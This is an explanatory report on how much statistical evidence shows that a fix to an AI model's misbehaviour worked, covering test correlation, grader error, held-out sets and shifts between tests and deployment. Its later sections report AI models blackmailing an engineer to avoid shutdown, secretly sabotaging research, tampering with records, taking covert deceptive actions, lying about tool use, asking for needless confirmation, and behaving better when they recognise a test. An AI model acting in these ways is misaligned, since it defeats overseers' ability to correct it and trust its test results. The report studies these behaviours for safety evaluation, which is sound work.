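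### Does evidence from before the fix still count?

The safest policy is to restart the test count after every change. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a test supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested. The main reason, given by Littlewood and Strigini, is that a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad that fault might be. This risk remains even after a long run of improvements. Zhao and colleagues fitted several trend models to 51 months of Waymo's road tests and found some useful for planning. They still refused to rely on such a trend for safety, because the latest update could have made the car much worse and the trend would not show it until the next failure.

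The case for restarting seems stronger for a language model than for ordinary software. A programmer can often change one function and leave the rest of the program alone, but further training can alter a model's answers on subjects unrelated to the fix. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, also counts the standing instructions, sampling settings, filters and routing as part of what a test assesses, so changing any of them can weaken earlier evidence even if the model stays the same.

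The old evidence is still useful, though, if the developer has good reason to think that the new version is no worse. Suppose earlier tests left a developer 95% sure that some other bad behaviour occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests, and the developer is 90% sure that the fix did not make this behaviour more common. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, so the developer can be at least 85% sure that the old limit still holds. More testing of the old version could not raise this guarantee above 90%, because it would not reduce the 10% doubt about the fix.

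*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works out a fuller version for a driverless car that moves from winter to summer driving. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In its example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios were worth about 120 clean summer ones. When the car already had 200 clean summer scenarios, the winter record raised confidence from 84% to 90% that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, and further winter driving would have added little. The car itself did not change, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. If a model has been retrained, its earlier test results should probably be discounted more heavily.

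Clean tests of the old model help mainly with behaviours that the developer was not trying to change. If the old model wrote insecure code in 1% of tests, and we assume that the fix didn't make this worse, we can conclude only that the new model's rate is at most about 1%. The old failures are useful for finding test inputs, but they can't help to show that the new rate is one in a million.

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends estimating the effect of the change directly instead of using the old system's record as the prior for the new one. If 100,000 clean tests of the old version count as much as tests of the new one, and the update has made the model worse, it takes many new failures to correct the estimate.

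### What could justify believing in a complete fix?

Conventional software can be free of a particular fault. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argued that good engineering practice is evidence for this kind of perfection, not for any particular failure rate. The idea fits a language model at temperature 1 less neatly, because the model gives every token some probability. Training can make a bad answer extremely unlikely but not impossible, so a "complete" fix has to mean a failure rate too low to matter. At one failure in a trillion, for example, a billion requests would have a 0.1% chance of producing any failure.

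Knowing the cause of a failure helps most when the fix removes that cause. Suppose a customer service model reveals private addresses because another program pastes the wrong customer's record into its prompt. Correcting that program removes the cause, and engineers can check the correction by reading the code. Training the model not to reveal addresses would deserve much less confidence, because the wrong records would still be in its prompts. Dubiński and colleagues knew the cause of their model's bad answers, but further training did not completely remove those answers.

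A simple safeguard outside the model can also support a strong belief. Zhao and colleagues justify their 90% figure by imagining a separate system that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods because it does so little. A comparable safeguard for a chatbot is a program that blocks any output containing a customer's account number, though it would miss a number spelled out in words. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that mathematical proofs have a similar weakness, because they apply to a formal description of a product and not to the product in the real world.

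The remaining source of prior knowledge is the developer's own record. If n earlier fixes of the same kind all turned out to be complete, the rule of succession gives the next one a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being complete. The rule assumes a uniform prior, which is less strange here because a method of fixing models could plausibly work almost always or almost never. Ten successes out of ten give 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes with no failures. The fixes have to be similar, and the developer has to watch each one in deployment for long enough to know that it worked. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the software industry had spent 20 years using its methods without recording how often they succeeded. AI developers could avoid that mistake by checking, for every fix that showed no failures in testing, whether users later ran into the behaviour anyway.

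## How many independent tests does a test set contain?

The bounds so far treat 10,000 runs as 10,000 independent tests. But a developer might write 100 scenarios and run the model 100 times on each. A model that handles a scenario safely on the first run will probably handle it safely on the second, so the second run adds less information than a new scenario would.

### Counting correlated runs

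Suppose a developer makes n runs in total, with m runs on each scenario. In this section r is the correlation between two runs on the same scenario, and p is the failure rate. If the m runs were independent, the variance of their average would be v/m, where v is the variance of a single run. Correlation adds an extra term for every pair of runs, and the variance becomes

(v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (m − 1)r the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective number of tests:

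n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With 100 scenarios, 100 runs on each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so the 10,000 runs are equivalent to about 198 independent tests. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%, or 15 million failures in a billion requests. Treating all the runs as independent would give a bound of 0.03%, or 300,000 failures.

More runs on the same scenarios barely help. As m grows, the effective number of tests approaches a limit of 200 here, which is the number of scenarios divided by r.

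When failures are rare, r is roughly the chance that a scenario that failed once will fail again on a second run. An r of 0.5 could mean that most scenarios never fail and a few fail half the time. Running a scenario a hundred times would almost certainly reveal whether it is one of those few. A clean result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that they make up less than 3% of scenarios and that the overall failure rate is below 1.5%. This is the worst case for a developer who knows only that r is 0.5. If failure rates across scenarios instead followed a beta distribution, a common smooth model, the same clean result would give a bound of about 0.6%.

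*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark, depending on the model. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, has 225 scenarios with 30 runs each, for a total of 6,750 runs. Treating the runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. That is almost exactly the square root of 30, so 30 runs of a scenario gave little more information than one.

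Different inputs can be correlated too. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of 0.74 between maths problems made from the same template, but only 0.037 between programming tasks from the same code repository. The next table applies a range of correlations to 10,000 clean tests from 100 sources.

| Correlation within a source | Effective number of tests | 95% upper confidence bound | Expected failures in one billion requests at that bound |
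|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 0.037 (tasks from one code repository) | 2,145 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% | 15 million |
| 0.74 (problems from one maths template) | 135 | 2.2% | 22 million |
| 1 | 100 | 3% | 30 million |

Even a correlation of 0.037 reduces the effective number of independent tests by almost four fifths. These measurements come from ordinary successes and failures at maths and programming, and rare safety failures may cluster more or less than these do.

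### Finding the correlation when every test passes

A developer can't estimate r from a test in which every run passes, because the calculation compares how much results differ between scenarios with how much they differ within a scenario, and here they don't differ at all. The usual alternative is to resample whole tasks at random and see how much the score changes. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, calculates its confidence intervals this way. But if every run passed, every resample would also contain only passes, and the interval would have zero width.

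Resampling can also give unreliable intervals when some runs fail. Qiu simulated tests of 40 programming tasks and resampled whole repositories to calculate 95% intervals. When the tasks came from two repositories, the intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. When all the tasks came from one repository, the intervals never contained it. Using the correlation from ten other systems' results raised both figures to about 95%.

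A developer who sees no failures after the fix would naturally estimate the correlation, r, from the model before the fix, which failed often enough to show one. But the fix may have changed r. If failures were already rare and the fix made every scenario ten times less likely to fail, it also cut r about tenfold. If it eliminated every kind of failure except one that still happens every time, r is now close to 1.

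The cautious choice is to set r to 1 and count each scenario as one test, however many times the model ran on it. A hundred scenarios with no failures then give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. If the developer made several scenarios from one template, it is more cautious to count templates instead.

### A current test with 25 scenarios

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and its GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%.

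*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Sol scored 1.1%, which is not a multiple of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably have several variants.

Suppose a future model never cheated in 125 runs of this test. If all the runs were independent, the upper bound on its cheating rate would be 2.4%. Counting each scenario as one independent test instead raises the bound to 11%, and counting each environment as one raises it to 24%. Running each variant 50 times instead of five would lower only the 2.4% figure.

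Small differences between scores mean little in a test of this size. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as the interval from 140 independent runs. A test like this can't show whether Astra cheats less than Sol, but it can easily distinguish both from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 62.8%.

Cheating can be concentrated in very few scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on another cheating benchmark, which was still in development. The model hardly ever cheated in most environments. Only two had a substantial number of cheating runs, and they brought the average to about 10%. Without those two environments, the measured rate would have been near zero.

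### More samples or more inputs?

Two experiments by Angell and colleagues bear on how to divide a test budget between repeated samples and new inputs. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to most requests when sampled 10,000 times per request. It gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

The experiment is a good reason to sample answers at the settings that real users will get, because a test that always takes the most likely answer can miss failures that sampling would produce. But for estimating the average failure rate, a run on a new random input is at least as informative as a repeat, and usually more so, which means a developer doesn't need to sample each input thousands of times. One sampled answer to each of 10,000 randomly drawn requests gives 10,000 independent tests, even if a few requests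 always fail and the rest never do.

Repeating a request helps measure the probability that it elicits the failure. This matters when a request is so dangerous that somebody will keep trying it. Two safe answers to a request for bomb instructions are little evidence that a user who asks 1,000 times will never get them.

In the second experiment, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings kept the meaning and were not designed to trick the model being tested. The researchers then estimated each elicitation probability by importance sampling and found that rewording a request could change it by several orders of magnitude.

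Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 in 10 million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, which asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%. A developer who ran the original wording 10,000 times would have about a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Even if the other 24 rewordings never failed, the average over all 25 would be 1.1%, about 86,000 times the estimate for the original.

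This example is extreme because it shows the worst of 25 rewordings. But it shows that a developer can measure one wording precisely and still learn almost nothing about how the AI handles the request as users will phrase it. Testing rewordings is therefore better than repeating one wording, but all 25 concern the same subject and may share a cause of failure. A developer should treat them as a cluster of correlated tests, not as 25 independent ones.

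If scenarios are expensive to write, some repetition is sensible. Under a standard result from survey sampling, the best number of runs per scenario is

√(c × (1 − r)/r),

where c is the cost of a new scenario divided by the cost of a run. If a scenario costs as much as 100 runs and r is 0.5, the best number is ten. For the price of 100 scenarios with 100 runs each, the developer could have about 182 scenarios with ten runs each. That raises the effective number of tests from 198 to about 330, and lowers the bound from 1.5% to 0.9%. A developer also needs at least two runs on some scenarios to estimate r at all.

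### When the grader misses failures

A clean test is really a test in which the grader flagged nothing. If the grader catches a share s of failures, it flags a share sp of all runs. The rule of three then limits sp to 3/n, and the bound on the failure rate becomes

3/(sn).

*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined AI agents that carry out transactions for users and found that a model grader caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If s, the share of failures the grader catches, is 0.2, the upper bound on the failure rate from 10,000 clean tests rises from 0.03% to 0.15%, or 1.5 million failures in a billion requests. On one of the paper's datasets, the grader flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a 0% failure rate reported by a grader puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels, because s is unknown without them.

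To estimate s, the developer needs failures that people have identified. The model produces few or none after the fix, so the developer has to use failures from before it. If the grader catches 45 of 50 old failures, the true share it catches could still be as low as 78%. If the developer assigns half of the allowed 5% error to this estimate and half to the test itself, the upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 clean tests rises from 3 to 4.7 in 10,000.

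The larger danger is that the fix changes s. Suppose the 45 failures the grader caught were blatant and the five it missed were subtle. If the fix removes only the blatant kind, the grader will miss every remaining failure and the test will show no failures. This is especially likely if the developer used the same grader to train the fix, because training then rewards any answer the grader passes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that applying the same grader error rates to several models requires justification, and the models before and after a fix count as different models for this purpose.

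Repeated runs can make up for failures that the grader misses at random, but not for failures that it misses every time. In the example with 100 scenarios and 100 runs of each, suppose a bad scenario fails half the time. If the grader catches a random fifth of failures, each run of a bad scenario has a 10% chance of being flagged, so 100 runs will almost certainly produce a flag, and the bound stays near 1.5%. If the grader instead catches failures in only a fifth of the bad scenarios and always misses them in the others, the bound rises to about 7.5%.

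Asking the same grader several times about one answer adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by one model provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A different grader is more likely to catch what the first one missed, unless both tend to miss the same errors.

The bound also depends on what the grader counts as a failure. Kaur notes that a stricter grader, which flags borderline answers, produces a higher failure rate for the same model. Two developers can compare their bounds only if their graders apply the same definition of failure.

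### When the grader raises false alarms

Graders also flag harmless answers. If a grader flags a share f of them, the total share of flagged runs is

sp + f(1 − p).

If the grader's false-alarm rate f is 0.1%, a perfect model would get about ten flags in 10,000 tests, and a model that fails once in a million requests would get practically the same number. False alarms therefore limit how low a failure rate the grader can measure on its own.

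Solving the equation for p gives the standard correction:

p = (q − f)/(s − f),

where q is the share of flagged runs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that scores without such a correction are generally biased, and estimates both error rates from answers that people have also labelled. *ScopeBench* has a grader that flags too much. It applies the correction only as a check on its main results, which combine the grader's flags with violations that a program can verify.

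For rare failures, the correction works only if the developer knows f very precisely. Suppose people check 1,000 harmless answers and find that the grader wrongly flagged one. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.005% to 0.47%. That range is far wider than a failure rate of one in a million.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a pass-or-fail test. The developer picks a limit, α, for the failure rate. People label a small set of answers to estimate s and f, and the grader then labels a much larger set alone. A model exactly at the limit would have a flagged share of f + (s − f)α. A model passes only if its flagged share is below that figure by a margin, which is wider when either set is small. With large enough sets, a model at or above the limit passes only about 5% of the time.

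The method works best for common failures, and one of the paper's main illustrations uses a limit of 25%. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, s estimated at 90% from 50 failures, and f estimated at 0.1% from 1,000 harmless answers, the formula allows at most one flag in 10,000 tests. False alarms alone would produce about ten flags, so even a model that never failed would pass only once in 2,000 attempts.

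With 100,000 labelled harmless answers, the formula would allow 11 flags and a perfect model would pass about 70% of the time. But a developer who can get people to check 100,000 answers could have them grade all 10,000 tests instead. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare.

For rare failures, it usually takes less work to have people review only the flagged answers. Ten flags in 10,000 tests take little time to check, and the review removes false alarms if the reviewers judge correctly, though they may not. For example, peralice at first mistook the flags on Fable 5.2 for bugs in the grader, then found on closer inspection that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

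Reviewing flags also doesn't find failures that the grader missed. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to look for cheating by AI agents. It refined the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but still describes the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

### Tests that helped to develop the fix

Developers usually test a fix, study the failures and train the model again. The tests that guided this training are no longer a fresh sample for the new version.

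Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of requests, and 10,000 tests find ten failures. The developer trains the model on those ten inputs until it passes them, but the model learns nothing more general. A second run of the same tests shows no failures, and the rule of three gives a bound of 0.03%. The true rate is still about 0.1%, or a million failures in a billion requests. The bound would be too low every time this happened, not just in an unlucky sample.

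Removing the ten inputs from the test set doesn't solve the problem. The old version had already passed the other 9,990. Those inputs can reveal new faults that the training introduced, but they provide very little evidence about whether the fix works on the kinds of input that used to fail.

Reusing tests weakens the limit more when the developer learns more from each round. If the developer learns only whether each version passed, and plans for up to 20 versions, the Bonferroni limit of 6/n still holds on the same tests. If the developer sees which ten of 10,000 tests failed, there are about 3 × 10³³ possible sets of ten, and each could have led to a different new version. Dividing the 5% among all of them raises the guaranteed limit to about 80/n, or 0.8%, which is 27 times the limit from 10,000 fresh tests with no failures.

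A held-out set avoids this problem. The developer puts some tests aside, finishes the fix without looking at them, and then runs them on the final version. Because these tests didn't influence that version, the chance that they all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ again, and the bound of 3/n applies. In the example above, the model that had memorised ten answers would have about a 0.005% chance of passing all 10,000 held-out tests.

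The protection lasts until the developer uses the results. If the final version fails some held-out tests and the developer trains on those failures, the next version needs a new held-out set. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that a developer who compares several graders should choose between them on separate data, not on the labelled answers later used to measure the chosen grader's error rates.

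A held-out set also has to come from different sources from the rest of the data. Qiu first split a set of maths problems separately at each difficulty level, so that no template appeared in both parts. But the easy and hard templates came from the same 100 original questions, and nearly all the questions behind the first part were also behind the held-out part. Splitting by original question removed the overlap. For a behavioural fix, this means keeping all rewordings and variants of a scenario in the same part.

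Holding tests back raises the upper bound on the failure rate that a clean result can support. A developer with 10,000 independent tests who reserves half of them gets a bound of 0.06% if none of the reserved tests fail, compared with 0.03% for a clean result on the full set. The full set would support the lower bound only if the developer had not used any of it to improve the fix.

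## Do rates measured in tests carry over to deployment?

A held-out test set covers only the kinds of input its builders included, even if it has 10,000 independent tests and a perfect grader. If no test fails, the upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate applies to inputs like those. Real users send a different mix of inputs, some of which may be unlike anything in the test set.

### When the mix of inputs changes

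Suppose 5% of a developer's tests ask for code, but 20% of real requests do. If the model fails only on code, its failure rate in deployment is four times its failure rate in the tests.

To make this general, divide all inputs into kinds. Let kind i make up a share tᵢ of the tests and a share dᵢ of deployment, and let the model fail on a share qᵢ of such inputs in both places. Then

test rate = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + …

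deployment rate = d₁q₁ + d₂q₂ + …

If no kind is more than w times as common in deployment as in the tests, each term in the second line is at most w times the term above it. The deployment rate is therefore at most w times the test rate, and after n clean tests its upper bound is

3w/n.

With 10,000 clean tests and w = 4, the bound is 0.12%, or 1.2 million failures in a billion requests. The 500 code tests alone give the same figure, because they bound the failure rate for code at 0.6% and code is 20% of deployment.

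Engineers met this problem in nuclear power stations, where a protection system has to shut down the reactor in several kinds of emergency. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example with 3,000 clean tests, only six of which cover the rarest kind of emergency. If real emergencies occur in the same proportions as the tests, the bound is 0.1%. If the rarest kind makes up 10.2% of real emergencies instead of 0.2%, w is 51 and the formula gives a bound of about 5%. The exact bound is 4%. The formula gives a higher figure because the rule of three is too pessimistic for a group of six tests.

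Solving this problem takes few extra tests if the developer knows which kind has too few. In the same example, 300 extra tests of the rarest emergency lower the worst case from 4% to just over 0.2% and increase the total number of tests by only 10%. An AI developer who expects a rare kind of request to become popular could likewise add tests of that kind.

A developer with test results can also reweight them. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes multiplying the results for each class of test by that class's expected share of use divided by its share of the test set. This corrects the estimated failure rate when some tests fail. If none fail, the estimate stays at zero and only the upper bound changes.

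The hard part for a language model is choosing the kinds, because users can type anything, whereas a reactor has a short list of emergencies. The formula also assumes that each kind fails equally often in the tests and in deployment, which may be false for a kind as broad as "code". If the model fails only on one odd format, and that format is 100 times as common in deployment as in the tests, w is 100 even if the shares of code, medicine and homework are the same in both.

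### Inputs that the tests lack

If some kind of input never appears in the tests, no value of w is large enough, and the tests don't limit how often the model fails on that kind. Let u be the share of such inputs in deployment. In the worst case the model fails on all of them, which adds u to the bound.

The next table assumes that the rest of deployment matches the tests.

| Share of deployment unlike any test | Failures in one billion requests at the bound, after 10,000 clean tests | The same, after 10 million clean tests |
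|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 million | 1 million |
| 1% | 10.3 million | 10 million |

If the tests leave out kinds of input that make up 0.1% of deployment use, failures on those inputs could raise the overall failure rate by as much as 0.1 percentage points, which is more than the 0.03% upper bound from 10,000 tests without a failure. Running a thousand times as many tests of the same kinds would barely help, because they would leave out the same inputs. The developer would do better to find out what those inputs are and test them.

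Assuming that every uncovered input fails is usually too pessimistic. If the old model failed on at most 10% of the uncovered inputs, and the fix did not make it worse there, the uncovered 0.1% adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. But the developer needs evidence for the 10%. The old model's average failure rate is not enough, because the model may have failed far more often on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones.

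### When hard tests overstate the rate

Many safety tests consist of requests chosen to provoke a failure. If real requests are less likely to cause one, the failure rate in tests is higher than the rate in deployment. Suppose hard requests make up 1% of deployment and the model never fails on the rest. After 10,000 tests on hard requests with no failures, the upper bound on the deployment failure rate is 1% of 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 failures in a billion requests. This is a hundred times lower than the usual bound, but only because of the assumption that the model never fails on ordinary requests.

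OpenAI's published figures show that a failure rate measured in tests can be far higher than the rate in deployment. The company's "Challenging Prompts" are real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content on 16.9% of the prompts for that category, but in only 13.7 of every 100,000 answers to real users. The test rate was about 1,200 times the deployment rate.

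For extremist content, the same kind of test did not predict failure rates with real users. Four successive models scored 0% on the hard prompts, but their rates with real users ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers. At the highest rate, a billion requests would produce 46,000 failures. GPT-5.4 also scored 0.0% on hard prompts about non-violent crime, but its rate with real users was 11.4 per 100,000.

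Developers tend to train against the failures they already know about, so prompts that were hard before a fix may no longer be hard after it. Finding no failures on those prompts then can't support a claim that real requests are even safer.

### A fix tested far from its training

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports the best-documented test of a fix on unfamiliar inputs. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme (secretly pursue goals that the developer did not intend). As a simpler stand-in for scheming, they measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

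*Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how the researchers taught a model a page of principles they had written, beginning with a ban on covert actions and strategic deception. They first put the principles in the prompt and collected runs in which the model both reasoned about them and acted honestly. They then trained the model to imitate those runs without the principles in the prompt. A second round of training rewarded only honest actions, regardless of the reasoning, so that the model would not learn to write reasoning that merely looked good.

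The training tasks were narrow. Each had a rule that made the task impossible to finish honestly, and the right response was to refuse and tell somebody. To keep the models from learning to refuse everything, training also included nearly identical tasks that they could finish without breaking the rule. By the end of training, the models took almost no covert actions on these tasks.

Other researchers built the tests separately. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports 26 evaluations spanning more than 180 environments. The evaluations covered behaviours that were not in the training tasks, such as sabotaging work and deliberately doing badly on a test.

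| Model | Covert actions before the fix | Covert actions after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.0% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The failure rate fell about thirtyfold on inputs unlike the training data, and much of that drop is probably real. Runs within an evaluation are correlated, so there are fewer independent tests than runs, but luck is unlikely to explain so large a drop in both models.

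The remaining 0.4% depends on what counts as a covert action. Hobbhahn says about six people spent several days reading the models' reasoning, and counted a run only if the reasoning showed a clear intention to deceive. A looser criterion would roughly double the rates. In some of the remaining cases the model never mentioned the principles, in others it cited them and lied anyway, and in a few it invented a principle that required it to lie.

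The fix worked less well on conversations that resembled real use. OpenAI also ran a set of realistic chats in which a model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. Deception on this set fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% reduction, compared with 97% for o3 on the other tests. OpenAI measured the two reductions in different ways, so they aren't directly comparable, and it says it does not fully understand the difference. A developer who had applied the thirtyfold reduction from the other tests to these chats would have predicted a rate of about 1%.

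Later changes to the model can also undo part of a fix. The researchers gave the repaired o4-mini more training on skills such as coding, using over a hundred times as much computing power as the fix itself. Its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. That is still far below the 8.7% measured before the fix, but nearly three times the rate a developer would have reported from testing straight after it.

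### Models that notice the test

Training against covert actions may teach a model not to deceive, or it may teach the model to recognise tests of deception and behave well during them, which would produce the same test results.

Evaluation awareness increased after training against scheming. The share of runs in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and the share for o4-mini rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. The share also rose from 2.0% to 20.6% in a separate OpenAI training run that involved no safety training, so training against scheming was not the only cause of such increases.

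These figures show only that awareness and good behaviour increased together, so the team edited o3's reasoning to see whether one affected the other. They took runs in which o3 had remarked that it was being tested, removed those remarks and let the model continue. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into runs that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Noticing a test therefore made o3 take fewer covert actions, but did not eliminate them.

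The effect on the bound follows from the formula for a changed mix of inputs, with "looks like a test" as one of the kinds. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests and never misbehaves in those. In deployment, it mistakes a share b of real requests for tests. If unrecognised inputs fail equally often in both places, then

w = (1 − b)/(1 − a).

If the model recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, w is 95. Only about 100 of the 10,000 clean tests provide any evidence, and the bound rises from 0.03% to almost 3%, or nearly 30 million failures in a billion requests. If the model recognises every test, the tests can't bound its failure rate in deployment.

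Current models are very good at spotting tests when asked. In an experiment in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judged whether each was a test or a real conversation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from standard test suites as tests, and 99.99% of those from tests of scheming. It also mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

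A model's ability to recognise tests matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In 26.8% of runs of those scheming tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. If the model behaves differently only when it writes such a remark, w is about 1.4 and the bound from 10,000 clean tests is 0.04%. If it behaves differently whenever it could recognise a test, there is no useful bound. We can't tell from the reasoning which is true, because a model may react to a cue without mentioning it.

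In the editing experiment, removing o3's awareness of being tested multiplied its covert actions by 24/13, or about 1.8. If the repaired o3 had silently recognised every test and awareness had the same effect on it, hiding the tests would raise its rate from 0.4% to about 0.7%, so the fix would still have removed most of the behaviour. This calculation is rough because a fix could itself teach a model to behave well in tests, which would make the multiplier much larger after training than before.

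Newer models may be harder to test. Hobbhahn reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed evaluation awareness in 54% of runs on the strictest measure and 80% on a slightly looser one. He says he could no longer trust its test results. More realistic tests would help, but he expects models to learn to recognise those too.

### A score of zero, and a wider search

In Anthropic's recent work on blackmail, a fix brought a test score to zero and researchers then looked further. In 2025, Anthropic gave models a fictional office job in which they learned that somebody was about to shut them down and could stop it by blackmailing an engineer. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to fix this.

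Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to do harm in scenarios similar to the tests reduced the rate of misbehaviour, averaged over blackmail and two related tests, only from 22% to 15%. When the model also explained its values in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of automated tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from that training it still misbehaved much more often than later Claude models. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have overestimated how well the fix worked.

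Kutasov and colleagues found that a different kind of training carried over better. They trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, whereas in the blackmail scenarios the model itself faces the dilemma and has to act. A small set of the advice conversations reduced misbehaviour on the original tests as much as a 28-times-larger set of scenarios resembling those tests, and the resulting model also did better on the broader tests. Improvement on tests unlike the training data is better evidence that a fix will work in deployment than improvement on tests that resemble that data.

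Anthropic used such methods for later models, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail test and similar tests. Kutasov and colleagues write that this score reflects the current set of tests and does not guarantee safety in all situations.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for other failures in Opus 4.5 and 13 other models. In one simulated research project, Opus 4.5 interfered with an experiment it objected to in 8 of 20 runs, although it always told the team. In another scenario, it tampered with company records in 2 of 20 runs, in ways that could hide evidence against the company's founder.

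These rates are weak evidence about deployment, because the researchers looked for scenarios that produced failures and developed some of them using Opus 4.5 itself. The rates also don't show that the model still blackmails people. If the fix was meant to stop blackmail, the score of zero is still valid, with the usual upper bound on the true rate. If it was meant to stop harmful independent action in general, the original tests lacked many of the relevant situations, some of which the researchers found in their search.

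Awareness of a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In the same search, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test more often than any other model, and it was the only one to secretly sabotage the research project more than once. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't.

### Replaying real conversations

The easiest way to make tests resemble deployment is to build them from real conversations. OpenAI's method, called deployment simulation, picks a random user message from a recent conversation. It keeps the conversation through that message and replaces the old model's answer with one from the unreleased model. Graders count the bad answers among hundreds of thousands of these, and the resulting rate is the forecast of how often the new model will give bad answers in deployment.

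This addresses several of the problems above. The sample contains common and odd requests in roughly their real proportions, so w should be close to 1 as long as usage doesn't change much. Testers don't have to guess in advance what might go wrong. The inputs also don't look like tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests.

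OpenAI's data still doesn't cover all of deployment. It includes only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow their data to be used for improving models. It leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and requests that other companies' software sends directly to the model. If a behaviour occurs mainly in those settings, the data could leave out a large share of its occurrences.

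The method also replays only one answer at a time, so it misses cases where a new model's earlier answers would have led the user to say something different. The researchers tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI tested the method on releases of its GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of bad behaviour. They registered one set of forecasts before the release, then improved the method and registered a second set in April, after the release but the day before anybody on the team looked at the real results.

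Five of the 20 behaviours show how varied the results were. The rates are per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Real rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
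| Using a browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

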